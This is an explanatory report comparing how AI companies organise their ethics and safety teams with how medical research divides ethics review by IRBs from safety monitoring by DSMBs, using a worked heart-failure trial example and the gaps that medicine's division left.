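# Separate or Merged Ethics and Safety Functions in AI Labs: Lessons from Medicine

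## What do ethics and safety teams do, and what would merging them mean?

Commenting on the departure of OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, a spokesperson said in August 2026 that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" at the company, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). Every company that builds advanced AI has to decide who is responsible for ethics, and whether the people who judge if a system is acceptable should also be the people who keep it from doing harm.

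Medicine has faced a similar choice for decades. In the United States, a committee must approve most research on people before it begins, and in many drug trials a different group of experts monitors the results for signs of injury once patients are taking the drug. Other offices handle dangerous microbes, ethical dilemmas in patient care, and hospital errors. AI companies have had far less time to decide how to divide such responsibilities. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says AI safety and AI ethics formed as research fields in the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use, though both fields borrow from older work on technology and industrial accidents. Companies have tended to copy the split between the fields, with some staff working on bias and privacy and others on catastrophic misuse.

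### Two questions about the same system

The people in an organisation's ethics function judge whether an activity is acceptable. They ask whether those affected agreed to it, whether it treats them fairly, who bears the burdens, and whether it violates anyone's rights or dignity. The people in the safety function work out what could go wrong, how often and how badly, and work to make harm rarer and less severe. AI companies often reserve the word "safety" for severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, so they may not count someone who works on biased hiring software as a safety person.

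Roytburg and Miller (2025) argue in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. When a model misbehaves, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher asks whose interests the objective served.

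Ethics and safety teams often reach the same answer. Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal fourteen-year-old girl to kill herself. Safety staff would focus on the predictable death, and ethics staff on the company's decision to expose a child to a risk she was in no position to accept. Either group would pull the feature, so in this case it hardly matters whether the teams are merged.

Logging private conversations to detect misuse is a harder case. Someone who wants help with a weapon can spread the request over weeks of innocent-looking questions, and the company can detect this only if it stores the conversations, links them to an account and lets somebody search them. Safety staff therefore want more storage and wider access. In a hypothetical case, ten of ten million users are seeking help with a weapon, and an automated filter catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand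 of the rest. Reviewers then open the conversations of about ten thousand innocent people to find nine dangerous ones. A safety team can fairly report that it catches 90% of attackers, while an ethics team will count the ten thousand and ask whether any of them knew that a stranger might read what they typed about a marriage or an illness.

Those records are unusually intimate. Zoe Hitzig, who worked on ethics and policy questions at OpenAI before resigning, called them an "archive of human candour" in a New York Times essay, according to City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?* Hitzig was objecting to a different use, advertising in ChatGPT, but a company's advertising department might also want to use records kept for catching attackers.

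A better filter would shrink this problem, but somebody would still have to decide how many strangers' private conversations can be exposed to catch nine attackers. If one team does both jobs, it makes that trade-off internally, perhaps without noticing. Two teams are more likely to argue about it openly, and then somebody above them has to decide.

However, the two kinds of judgement overlap. People need to know a risk's size to judge whether it is acceptable, and they have to decide how much harm is tolerable before they can set a safety threshold. A good part of medicine's best-known ethics review is also a safety review. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the US health department's rules for research on people, requires an ethics committee to check consent, the fair selection of subjects, that researchers have minimised the risks and, where appropriate, that they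 will monitor the data to keep subjects safe.

### Who does this work in medicine

Two groups matter most for research. An institutional review board (IRB) is the US committee that must approve research on people before it starts and reviews it as it continues; other countries call it a research ethics committee. A data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) is an independent expert group that looks at a trial's accumulating results and advises whether to continue, change or stop. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prefers the name "data monitoring committee" in its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024).

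A drug regulator, such as the FDA, is the government agency that decides whether a company may test a drug on people and later whether it may sell it. It can also halt a trial. A biosafety committee reviews laboratory work with pathogens or engineered genetic material. It mainly considers the risks to laboratory workers and the public, who never signed a consent form.

For ordinary care, hospitals have an ethics committee that advises doctors and families on hard cases, such as whether to withdraw life support from a patient who can no longer speak for herself. The patient safety and quality department collects error reports and runs quality improvement, meaning organised efforts to make existing care safer or better, usually outside research rules. Risk management protects the hospital against lawsuits and financial loss. Like the patient safety staff, its staff often want to prevent injuries,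 since injured patients may sue, but they may be less willing to write down what went wrong.

### Who does it in AI companies

Frontier safety teams work on severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Responsible AI is the usual company name for work on fairness, privacy, content harms and effects on users and society. Once a product is released, trust and safety teams enforce the rules for its use, remove abusive content and close accounts. Policy teams write the rules for users, represent the company before governments, or do both.

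No team on this list matches "ethics" or "safety" exactly. Trust and safety staff, for example, judge what is fair whenever they close an account on thin evidence. The Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, the ethicist who left OpenAI, worked on approaches to model development, how humans interact with AI and the debate over machine consciousness. That work is quite different from the privacy and content work of a typical responsible AI team.

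### Five dimensions of separation

In a separate structure, ethics and safety teams have different staff, remits and reporting lines, and reach their judgements independently. In a merged structure, one team or one head is responsible for both. Real organisations are seldom fully separate or fully merged, because they can separate or merge at least five things: remit, staff, reporting line, access to information, and stop authority. Stop authority is the power to delay or halt a study or launch, rather than only advise on it.

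A group's remit is what it has the job of judging, and its name can be a poor guide to that. The name of Google's responsibility team, which has about 90 people, suggests that it handles responsible AI, but the team also assesses whether Google's Gemini models pose chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, according to a short Russian news item, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Its remit therefore merges ethics and safety. Ethics remits also differ in width. Under the HHS rules, IRBs are to leave aside the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, whereas technology companies hire ethicists in large part to think about effects on wider society.

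Ethics and safety teams can overlap in staff but keep separate remits. According to the law firm Hall Render (2024), the FDA's draft guidance recommends adding a medical ethicist to the monitoring board when a trial carries significant risks or matters broadly for public health. The ethicist brings different training to the board's work, but the board does not become an ethics committee.

AI companies may find it harder to recruit people who know both fields. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of co-author links were between people in the same field. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had published on both subjects. The true share of people who know both fields is probably lower, because the study sorted papers using keyword lists and counted a paper as "mixed" if it had a single match from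 each list. Still, many people on a merged team would be working with the other group for the first time.

Most press attention goes to the reporting line, where the word "merge" can be ambiguous. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, now vice president of research and safety. This merged safety with research, the side of the company that builds the models. In this report, "merged structure" means joining safety with ethics, which OpenAI's change did not do. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the change would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

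Google moved its responsibility team the other way, out of its AI laboratory, DeepMind, and into its global affairs organisation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports worries inside the company that the team would lose independence, because the move brings it closer to corporate lobbying and public policy. The move separates the team from the model builders but puts it under new managers who have interests of their own.

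Groups that otherwise look close can have different access to information, and medicine separates them this way on purpose. While a trial is running, a monitoring board is often the only group that sees unblinded results, which show which patients got the drug, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes. The researchers treating those patients don't see these results, so early trends can't influence how they treat or assess anyone. In an AI company the equivalent is access to unreleased models, test results and launch plans. The barriers there tend to follow the organisation chart and were not designed to protect an experiment. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* lists loss of access among the fears about Google's move, alongside a weaker ability to detect threats.

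Stop authority is the hardest dimension for outsiders to see. An IRB has this authority. Cal State East Bay's *Criteria for Approval or Suspension of Research* reproduces the federal rules, under which university officials may turn down a study that the IRB approved but may not approve one that the IRB has not approved. The IRB can also suspend or end its approval later, for instance after unexpected serious harm. A DSMB has the best view of the danger but can only advise. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) explains that the sponsor, usually the company paying for the trial, convenes the board, which then recommends to the sponsor whether to continue. The board's advice carries great weight because of custom and the sponsor's fear of ignoring it.

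The dimensions can combine in ways that neither "separate" nor "merged" describes. A company could place ethics and safety under one vice president but require written approval from each before a launch, which would merge the reporting line and keep the stop authority separate. It could also give the two teams different bosses and a shared database of test results. OpenAI's reply about its ethicist describes another arrangement, in which ethics is dispersed among research teams. Bakalar similarly told a conference that ethics is everyone's responsibility. Dispersal gives everyone the remit but leaves unclear who holds the stop authority. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* raised nearly the same question, asking who inside OpenAI can say that a model has gone too far.

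A third option, the coordinated structure, lies between separate and merged. The ethics and safety teams make separate judgments but share an intake process, information and a decision-maker. For the logging proposal, one form would go to both teams. Safety staff would estimate how many attackers the company would catch if it kept conversations for a month or for a year, and ethics staff would write their own assessment from the same figures. One named executive would read both documents and decide.

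Google DeepMind had parts of this arrangement in April 2025. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a council on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks). It worked closely with a broader Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed projects against the company's AI principles. The paper does not specify who decided when the councils disagreed. Unless that is settled, coordination can amount to only discussion between two committees.

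### Dividing by harm and dividing by task

Whether ethics and safety are separate or merged, the work has to be divided, and AI companies mostly divide it by kind of harm. Frontier safety teams handle weapons and loss of control, while responsible AI teams handle bias and privacy. This makes sense because a biologist and a specialist in discrimination law know different things. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) grant that this division can work well in institutions, but they warn against a "you handle fairness, we handle alignment" version, in which neither side handles the problems that belong to both. They used an AI model to classify 3,555 research papers and found that 95.4% did not engage substantially with the relationship between the two fields. That figure is less worrying than it sounds, because most papers on a narrow technical subject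 ignore neighboring fields. The number of papers that tried to connect the two, 59, may be more informative.

Medical research mostly divides the work by task instead. One body gives permission beforehand, another monitors during the study, and others audit afterwards. The division isn't strict, since IRBs also conduct continuing review, the drug regulator is involved at every stage, and the biosafety committee exists to deal with one kind of hazard. But the principle differs from the AI companies' in a way that matters for hard cases, because whoever gives permission has to consider every kind of harm the study might do to its subjects, and someone else checks how it turned out.

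Under a division by harm, the logging proposal would probably start in frontier safety, as a measure against weapons, and the privacy staff would be consulted late or only as a courtesy. Under a division by task, a permission body would weigh the danger from attackers against the effect on the ten thousand innocent users before anyone stored a conversation. It might allow logging for ninety days, with limits on who may read what. Monitors would then count how often the filter was wrong, and auditors would check whether reviewers kept to the limits. The risk in this arrangement lies in the handovers between these groups. If the monitors find that the filter flags fifty thousand innocent people, and nobody has the job of telling the permission body, the logging will continue under an approval based on ten thousand.

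## How did medical research divide ethics review from safety monitoring?

The division between ethics review by IRBs and safety monitoring by DSMBs was unplanned. The two kinds of board arose from separate problems in the 1960s and 1970s, and the US government wrote most of the rules connecting them afterwards.

### Two origins

Monitoring boards grew out of large government trials. In the early 1960s, US agencies began testing treatments meant to prevent deaths from conditions such as heart attacks, with patients spread over many hospitals. These trials last for years, and someone has to review the deaths as they are reported. In 1967, an outside group advising the National Heart Institute proposed a formal committee to do this, in what is now known as the Greenberg Report. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) gives the group's reasoning,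 which was that people closely involved in designing and running a trial may not be fully objective about early signs of trouble, so outside experts should look for them instead. Even an honest doctor who has spent five years on a drug can attribute a run of deaths to bad luck.

Congress gave the IRB system its legal basis after a scandal over a syphilis study. From 1932, doctors from the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease affected them. The doctors did not tell the men what they had, and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. The press exposed the study in 1972. The National Research Act of 1974 then required institutions seeking federal health funding for research on people to have review boards, and created a national commission to identify ethical principles for such research. The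 commission's Belmont Report, published in April 1979, named three: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and seeking benefit) and justice.

A monitoring board would have done little for the men at Tuskegee, because their doctors already had decades of data on who was dying. Collecting that data was the purpose of the study. The men needed someone with the power to reject the study itself. An institutional review board (IRB) has that power, but its approval does little to protect a patient whose drug turns out to be dangerous eight months into a trial, because nobody knew about the danger when the IRB met.

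Formal rules for monitoring came slowly. In June 1979 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, adopted the principle that every clinical trial should have some provision for monitoring, though it expected the lead researcher to do the monitoring in many cases. The *Policy for Data and Safety Monitoring* (NIH, 1998) required a DSMB for multi-site trials that carry potential risk to participants, and called monitoring "distinct" from IRB review. *Further Guidance on a Data and Safety Monitoring* (NIH, 2000) also required researchers to submit a monitoring plan before starting smaller, earlier-phase trials.

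Drug companies seldom used monitoring boards until the 1990s. The FDA attributes the change partly to joint projects with government agencies that insisted on boards, and partly to IRBs, which worried about patient safety in trials spread over many hospitals. FDA regulations still require a board only for emergency research on patients who cannot consent, such as people who arrive at the hospital unconscious. There the board seems to make up, in part, for the missing ethical safeguard of consent. For other trials the FDA only recommends a board, but it does so strongly when participants risk death or serious illness.

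### Before the first patient

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new heart failure drug prevents deaths. It plans to enrol 400 patients at 20 hospitals and follow each for two years. A computer assigns half of them to the drug and half to a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who has which. The company is the trial's sponsor, and its staff write the protocol, which sets out who may enter the trial, what they receive and how the company will analyse the results.

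The FDA sees the protocol early, along with the results of laboratory, animal and any earlier human studies. It has 30 days to object and can impose a clinical hold, which bars the company from giving patients the drug until the company has dealt with the problem. The FDA can also impose a hold after the trial has started, and the hold can cover every hospital in the trial.

The doctors leading the trial at each hospital, known as investigators, also need approval from an IRB. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an IRB has at least five members. At least one must be mainly concerned with science, at least one with something other than science, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, although one person can fill two of these places. The members read the protocol, the consent form and the background evidence. Section 46.111 of title 45 lets them approve the trial only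 if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The researchers have minimised the risks, by using sound research design and, where they can, procedures that the patients would undergo anyway.
2. The risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and to the importance of the knowledge.
3. The selection of subjects is fair.
4. The researchers will seek informed consent from each subject or the subject's legal representative.
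5. They will document that consent, unless the IRB properly waives the paperwork.
6. Where appropriate, the plan makes adequate provision for monitoring the data to keep subjects safe.
7. Where appropriate, the plan protects subjects' privacy and the confidentiality of their data.

The plan also needs extra safeguards if some subjects are vulnerable to pressure, as children and prisoners are. These rules apply to research that federal agencies conduct or fund. A company's drug trial falls under the FDA's parallel rules, which have almost the same wording on monitoring (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

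The sixth condition formally links the two bodies. It requires the IRB to make sure that someone monitors the data, though the IRB need not do so itself, and institutions differ on which studies such monitoring is "appropriate" for. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Monitoring Data for Participant Safety* applies the condition to all research that poses more than minimal risk, and includes psychological, economic and social harms among the things to monitor. *Data monitoring safety and the 6th criterion for approval*, from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, points out that monitoring can also reveal a treatment working much better than expected, in which case it may be unethical to keep giving half the patients a placebo.

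For the heart-failure trial, an IRB would almost certainly ask for a DSMB. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) says in *Data and Safety Monitoring Plans and Boards* that its IRB generally expects one for large late-stage trials unless the risks are low. Investigators must tell the IRB who will sit on the board, what data it will see, how often it will meet and what it may recommend. A hospital may have no authority to change a sponsor's plan for 20 sites, but UCSF reports numerous cases in which concerns from local IRBs and investigators led to changes. The University of Southern California also lets its IRBs decide whether a study needs a monitoring board, but does not let them act as one.

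The IRB decides by a majority of the members present, who must include at least one whose main concerns are non-scientific. It can approve the trial, require changes or refuse. It reports its decision in writing to the investigator and the institution, and if it refuses, it must give reasons and let the investigator respond.

The sponsor appoints the DSMB, which can have as few as three members. Most are doctors in the relevant specialty, and the FDA wants at least one to be a statistician who knows how to analyse unfinished trials. Apart from their fee, members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. The FDA also warns against appointing people with strong views about the treatment. The board and the sponsor agree on a charter that sets the board's tasks, meetings and access to data, ideally before the first patient enrols. If they wrote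 the charter after seeing some results, they would find it hard to show that the results hadn't influenced it.

### While patients take the drug

Doctors at each hospital record adverse events and report them to the sponsor. An adverse event is any harm to a participant, whether or not the treatment caused it. If an event is serious and unexpected, and there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it, the sponsor must tell the FDA and the other investigators.

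This system works well for injuries that are rare without the drug, because a single case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe blistering skin reaction, can be enough to raise suspicion. It works badly for deaths in a heart-failure trial, because some patients would have died anyway, and no doctor can tell from one death whether the drug caused it. Finding out requires comparing the death rates on the drug and on placebo, which almost nobody in the trial is allowed to do.

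The FDA wants three groups to work without knowing who received the drug: the steering committee that manages the trial, the staff who check records at the hospitals, and the panel that decides whether an event counts as a heart attack. A sponsor may set up a separate safety group that learns which treatment a patient received when a serious event occurs, but the FDA thinks this group should not see whether the drug is working.

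A data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) usually meets in two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and some investigators can discuss recruitment, dropouts and late paperwork with the board. The sponsor and investigators then leave, and a statistician shows the board the results for each treatment group. Some have argued that the groups should be labeled only "Group A" and "Group B", to keep board members impartial. The FDA recommends giving the board the actual assignments, because it has to weigh a drug's harms against its benefits and can't do that without knowing which group took the drug.

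Trials differ considerably in how closely their safety boards monitor them. In a French trial of an epilepsy drug in intensive care, the board met once a year (protocol in *Valproic Acid as an Adjuvant Treatment for Generalized Convulsive Status Epilepticus*). In a trial for patients whose hearts had stopped, the board reviews unblinded safety data each time another 15 participants complete 30 days of follow-up (protocol in *Early use of levosimendan to improve survival and neurological outcomes*).

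After its closed session, the board makes a recommendation to the sponsor, or to the steering committee if the sponsor prefers. It usually recommends continuing as planned, but it may also advise a lower dose, a new warning in the consent form, a pause or an end to the trial. The board's role is advisory, and in the French epilepsy trial the sponsor kept the power to make every decision. A Dutch trial in teenagers with inflammatory bowel disease gave the advice more force, although the board still couldn't stop the trial. The protocol *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)* required a sponsor that did not fully follow the board's advice to send that advice to the ethics committee, with a written explanation.

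The IRB keeps working during the trial. For a risky study like this one, it reviews its approval at least once a year, and its members may observe a consent interview or send someone else to. The sponsor needs the IRB's agreement before changing the protocol, unless the change removes an immediate danger to patients. In NIH-funded trials, the IRB also receives a short report after each DSMB meeting. Under NIH's *Guidance on Reporting Adverse Events to Institutional Review Boards* (1999), this report covers the harms seen across all hospitals but doesn't separate them by treatment group.

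When the last patient finishes, the sponsor learns who took the drug and analyses the results. If the results look good, the sponsor applies to the FDA for permission to sell the drug. At that point, the FDA can ask for the minutes of the monitoring board's closed meetings and the data behind each interim analysis. The IRB's yearly reviews can generally stop once only data analysis remains.

### What the pooled death rate hides

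The planners of the heart-failure trial expected about 8% of the 400 patients, or 32, to die in the first year. They scheduled one analysis after a year and another at the end. After a year, 34 patients (8.5%) had died, and chance alone could easily have produced the two extra deaths. Of the patients who died, 24 had been taking the drug and 10 the placebo.

| Who | What they see after a year | What they may do |
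|---|---|---|
| Investigator at one hospital | One or two deaths among about 20 patients, treatment unknown | Take a patient off the drug, report the deaths |
| That hospital's IRB | The same deaths, and a summary for the whole trial without results by group | Suspend or end its approval |
| Sponsor | 34 deaths among 400 patients | Change or stop the trial |
| FDA | The sponsor's safety reports | Put the trial on hold |
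| DSMB | 24 deaths among 200 patients on the drug, 10 among 200 on placebo | Advise the sponsor |

A pooled total of 34 deaths among 400 patients cannot show whether a drug is killing people or saving them. The total would be the same if 10 patients had died on the drug and 24 on placebo, or the reverse. An IRB could carefully read every report it received and still have no reason to worry.

The DSMB sees a death rate of 12% on the drug against 5% on placebo. Its statistician then asks how easily chance could produce a gap of seven percentage points. If the drug made no difference, both groups would have a true death rate of around 8.5%, and the typical chance gap between two groups of 200 would be

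√(0.085 × 0.915 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. Dividing 7 by 2.8 gives a z-score of about 2.5, which means the gap is two and a half times the typical chance gap. Chance would produce one at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 1.2% of the time.

In a finished trial with a single analysis, most researchers would call this statistically significant, because it passes the usual cut-off, a z of 1.96, which a useless drug would pass by luck only 5% of the time. But this board is looking at an unfinished trial that will have a second analysis, and each analysis adds a chance of a false positive. If both analyses used the usual cut-off, a trial of a useless drug would show an "effect" about 8% of the time. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a method that keeps the total at 5% by requiring very strong evidence early on.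 With two evenly spaced analyses, their cut-off is a z of about 2.80 at the first and 1.98 at the second.

The heart-failure trial has not crossed this boundary. It would have if one of the ten patients who died on placebo had been taking the drug instead, since 25 deaths on the drug against 9 on placebo gives a z of about 2.9. It would be odd to decide what happens to 400 people based on so small a difference. The FDA treats such boundaries as guidelines, which a board may depart from when the rest of the data supports a different decision.

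So the board has to use its judgement. It could check whether the drug group was sicker at the start, whether the extra deaths have a common cause, and whether trials of similar drugs found similar results. It could also advise a pause in treatment and ask for updated figures in a month. But if the drug really causes the difference and the death rates stay the same, another year of treatment will kill about 12 more of the 176 surviving patients in the drug group. The company designed this drug to prevent deaths, so there is no obvious benefit to outweigh those deaths, and most boards would probably advise stopping or at least pausing.

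Here, a board set up to monitor safety has to decide how many deaths it is acceptable to risk for a more certain answer, which is as much an ethical question as a statistical one. Like the FDA, NIH allows for this. Its 1998 policy lists bioethicists among the experts a board may need.

### Why boards accept weaker evidence of harm

Many boards avoid part of this difficulty by setting a less strict threshold for harm than for benefit, which the FDA considers usually appropriate. If the heart-failure trial's charter had set the harm threshold at a z of 2.0, the result would have crossed it by a clear margin.

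There is a statistical argument for treating trials stopped early for benefit differently from those stopped for harm. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary helps protect the public from an ineffective drug that looks effective by chance in an early analysis. A trial that stops because the drug seems dangerous will not put that drug on the market, so it doesn't need the same protection. The FDA makes a similar point about trials that stop because they are unlikely to succeed.

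The ethical argument depends on who a mistake would harm. When a board waits for firm proof that a drug works, some patients stay on placebo longer, but the evidence could change the treatment of thousands. Waiting for firm proof of harm keeps patients on a drug that may be killing them, and few people need a more exact measure of the danger if nobody is going to use the drug.

A looser threshold produces more false alarms. At a z of 2.0, a drug with no effect on survival would wrongly look harmful at this first analysis in about one trial in 44, compared with one in about 390 at 2.80. The problem grows when a board compares many kinds of injury. If it checks 20 unrelated kinds at the usual 5% cut-off, it will find at least one difference that is due only to chance 64% of the time.

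The FDA also describes cases where a board should want firmer evidence of harm before stopping a trial. If the heart-failure drug were clearly preventing deaths but seemed to cause some strokes, stopping at the first hint of harm might deprive future patients of a drug that would do them more good than harm. The board would therefore have reason to continue until it could measure both effects.

### Why not give both jobs to one committee?

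Ethics review and safety monitoring require different expertise. Most IRB members lack the statistical training to interpret unfinished trial data, and a monitoring board of three specialists may know little about how a frightened patient reads a consent form. This argument is limited because either body can bring in outside help. An IRB, for example, may invite experts to advise it, although they cannot vote.

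Lay membership matters more for ethics review than for safety monitoring. In 1969 a government panel of medical experts reviewed the Tuskegee study and advised continuing it. A lay member might not have changed the outcome, but a group of doctors can easily come to accept practices that an outsider would find appalling. Monitoring boards, unlike ethics boards, are not required to include lay members, though the FDA suggests that someone with the disease, or a close relative, may be a useful member in some trials.

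Independence is a weaker reason for separating the two bodies than it first appears, because neither is fully independent. Many IRBs belong to the hospital or university running the research. USC acknowledges that monitoring boards are "rarely totally independent", since the sponsor usually chooses the members, gives them their task and pays them. Very strict independence rules would exclude many of the people who know the field best, who have often worked with companies in it. Still, the two bodies depend on different institutions, so a sponsor that influences its board does not automatically influence the IRB.

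The strongest reason to separate safety monitoring from ethics review is the need to keep interim results secret. If each of the 20 hospitals used its own IRB, at least 100 people would learn that the drug seemed to more than double the death rate, and many of them would work alongside the doctors treating the patients. Some of those doctors would hear about it and take their patients off the drug. If the early difference were only luck, the trial might collapse without showing whether the drug worked. Federally funded trials in the US now generally use one IRB for all sites, which makes a leak less likely but does not remove the problem.

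The sponsor has its own reasons not to see the interim results. Halfway through, it may want to change how the trial measures success, perhaps because another company has published new findings. Outsiders can believe that reason if the sponsor hasn't seen the interim results; otherwise, they will suspect it of choosing a measure on which the drug is already doing well.

But secrecy requires only a small closed group with access to the data, and that group could in principle be part of a larger ethics body. The National Academies' *Improving Protection Through Oversight and Data and Safety Monitoring* describes the Institute of Medicine's later proposal for something closer to this, a single protection program responsible for both kinds of oversight. Under the separate arrangement, an IRB has to rely on reports that leave out the most important comparison and sometimes don't reach it in a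 useful form. If the board in the heart-failure trial decides to wait a month for more data, the IRBs may read only that the trial can continue, and they will not learn that 24 patients died on the drug and 10 on placebo.

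## Where did that division leave gaps and duplicated work?

After medicine split oversight among several bodies, important findings sometimes failed to reach the people who needed them, and IRBs received more injury reports than they could interpret. Gene therapy trials had up to four reviewers each, and a teenager's death in 1999 revealed that some reviewers knew little about the others' decisions.

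### Advice that stops at the sponsor

A monitoring board gives its advice to the sponsor, which then decides what to tell the IRBs. MRCT Center's *Navigating Interactions Between DMCs and IRBs* (2021), a summary of a meeting held by a clinical trials group at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, describes this as the usual route and notes that boards and IRBs rarely communicate directly. IRBs must make sure that someone is monitoring the trial properly, but they don't always learn why a board made a recommendation or, if the sponsor rejected it, why.

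Decisions that only the board can make can have serious consequences for participants. In a large trial of tamoxifen, a drug meant to prevent breast cancer in women at high risk, the board's second look at the results showed 89 invasive cancers among women on placebo and 45 among women on the drug. The trial continued, and by the fourth and final look another 65 women on placebo had developed cancer, against 40 on tamoxifen, bringing the totals to 154 and 85. If the drug would have worked equally well for the placebo group over that period, taking it could have spared about 25 of them. There were respectable reasons to continue, since tamoxifen can also cause uterine cancer and blood clots, and measuring those harms takes time. But the board had to judge how much risk some women should bear for better evidence, and the IRBs that had approved the trial took no part in that judgement because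 they couldn't see the figures.

People at the MRCT Center's meeting disagreed about how much this matters. Those who had worked with good monitoring boards saw little need for change. Others doubted that every board knew how to do its job, noting that no formal training or international standards exist for members. The participants had relevant experience, but the meeting wasn't a survey, so it can't show how often either group is right.

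*Data and Safety Monitoring Boards in NIH Clinical Trials* (2013), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examines monitoring boards more systematically. It covers all 44 large, multi-site, NIH-funded trials that carried potential risk and finished in 2009 or 2010. The auditors read the records of 399 closed board meetings from 39 of the trials. They also surveyed board members (180 of 251 replied) and lead researchers (only 30 of 69 replied).

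The boards mostly did what NIH asked of them. They met regularly, and 91% of their meetings ended in a recommendation. They advised stopping seven trials, and all seven ended. They gave this advice for four trials because the treatment wasn't working, for three because too few patients were joining, and for none because of harm to patients.

The auditors were more worried about the boards' access to data. In 14 of the 39 trials, the board reviewed only masked data at every meeting, so its members never knew which patients were getting the treatment. The auditors could not tell whether these boards had asked for unmasked data. Only four of the ten NIH institutes that funded the trials mentioned access to unmasked data in their policies.

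Boards also had little ethical expertise. Just 15 of the 180 members who replied were bioethicists, and a third of the members and lead researchers surveyed thought there were too few. Staff at two institutes said bioethicists are hard to recruit because they have little experience with clinical trials.

The study did not examine communication between boards and IRBs, but one institute's response to the auditors is relevant. Under NIH policy, the institute that funds a trial should make sure that the board's recommendations reach the IRB. The auditors had no meeting records for five of the 44 trials. One institute funded all five and told the auditors that it doesn't receive documents from board meetings.

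### Should the two bodies talk?

One reason to keep boards and IRBs separate is that boards receive long statistical reports, which an IRB with hundreds of other studies to review would struggle to read. IRB members might also misread an early trend or let it influence their later decisions about the trial, and information could leak.

In practice, boards kept interim data less secret than this argument suggests. The Inspector General's office found that staff from nine of the ten institutes attended closed meetings where boards reviewed these data. The institutes funded the trials and had an interest in the results. Half of the lead researchers who replied thought institute staff should not attend, while NIH answered that the staff's presence was not a conflict of interest. If a funder's staff can attend without ruining the trial, one trusted person from the IRB probably could too.

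Some participants at the MRCT Center's meeting suggested that boards could explain their reasoning to IRBs without sharing data. This is hard to do, because even a statement without numbers, such as "We considered stopping because of deaths on the drug," reveals the direction of the results. While a trial is going normally, such explanations would probably do more harm than good.

When a sponsor rejects its board's advice, confidentiality agreements leave board members few options beyond resigning or going public. The meeting therefore considered a charter clause that would let the board contact the IRB directly if the sponsor's actions worried it. This seems the most useful of the proposals because it ordinarily keeps the results secret but lets the board alert the IRB when patients may be in danger.

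Attendees described a single-disease research network that already does something similar. It requires sponsors to send the IRB both the board's recommendation and the sponsor's decision about it, and it appoints a liaison who can carry questions between the board and the IRB. Attendees also proposed that sponsors give IRBs a checklist before the trial starts, covering who sits on the board, how often it will meet and what would trigger an emergency meeting. The sponsor would withhold some statistical details of the board's plan, because a reader could use them to infer how the trial was going.

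### Injury reports without a denominator

IRBs received a lot of mail about trials but little useful information. For years, investigators commonly sent their own IRBs the sponsor's letters about serious, unexpected injuries, in case one described a problem the IRB ought to know about.

Suppose the company running the heart-failure trial sends out 50 such letters, each about one event. If each of the 20 hospitals uses its own IRB, the IRBs receive 1,000 copies in total. An IRB that oversees 40 such trials would receive 2,000 letters, which would take one person about a month to read at five minutes each.

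Reading the letters would achieve very little. One letter might report that a 70-year-old woman in another city had kidney failure. To interpret it, the IRB would need to know how many of the 400 patients had kidney failure and how many of those were taking the drug. The same letter could come from a trial with six cases on the drug and none on placebo, which would be alarming, or from one with three cases in each group, which would not.

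Stephanie Zafonte, who has worked on research oversight at NIH, says in *Avoid mission creep, blurred boundaries for IRB* that, as a result, people report anything they are unsure about because they fear being liable for an omission. IRBs then find it "almost impossible" to pick out the events that matter. She proposes that the monitoring board assess the injuries and send its conclusions to the IRB. That requires a capable board and a good monitoring plan, but when Zafonte reviewed several hundred protocols at NIH, she found that some plans were very short or missing.

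In January 2009, the FDA issued guidance to reduce the volume of reports. It advised investigators to report an event to the IRB only if it was unexpected, serious and likely to affect how the trial should run, for example by requiring a new warning in the consent form. A single case usually doesn't meet these criteria unless the injury rarely occurs without a drug, as with Stevens-Johnson syndrome. For more common problems, such as kidney failure in elderly heart patients, the sponsor should analyse the cases together and tell the IRB what it concluded.

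This made the reports fewer and more informative, at least where people followed the nonbinding guidance. It also left more of the interpretation to the sponsor. Instead of 50 letters it couldn't interpret, an IRB may now receive one analysis from the company that hopes to sell the drug, with no way to check it.

### Four reviewers for one experiment

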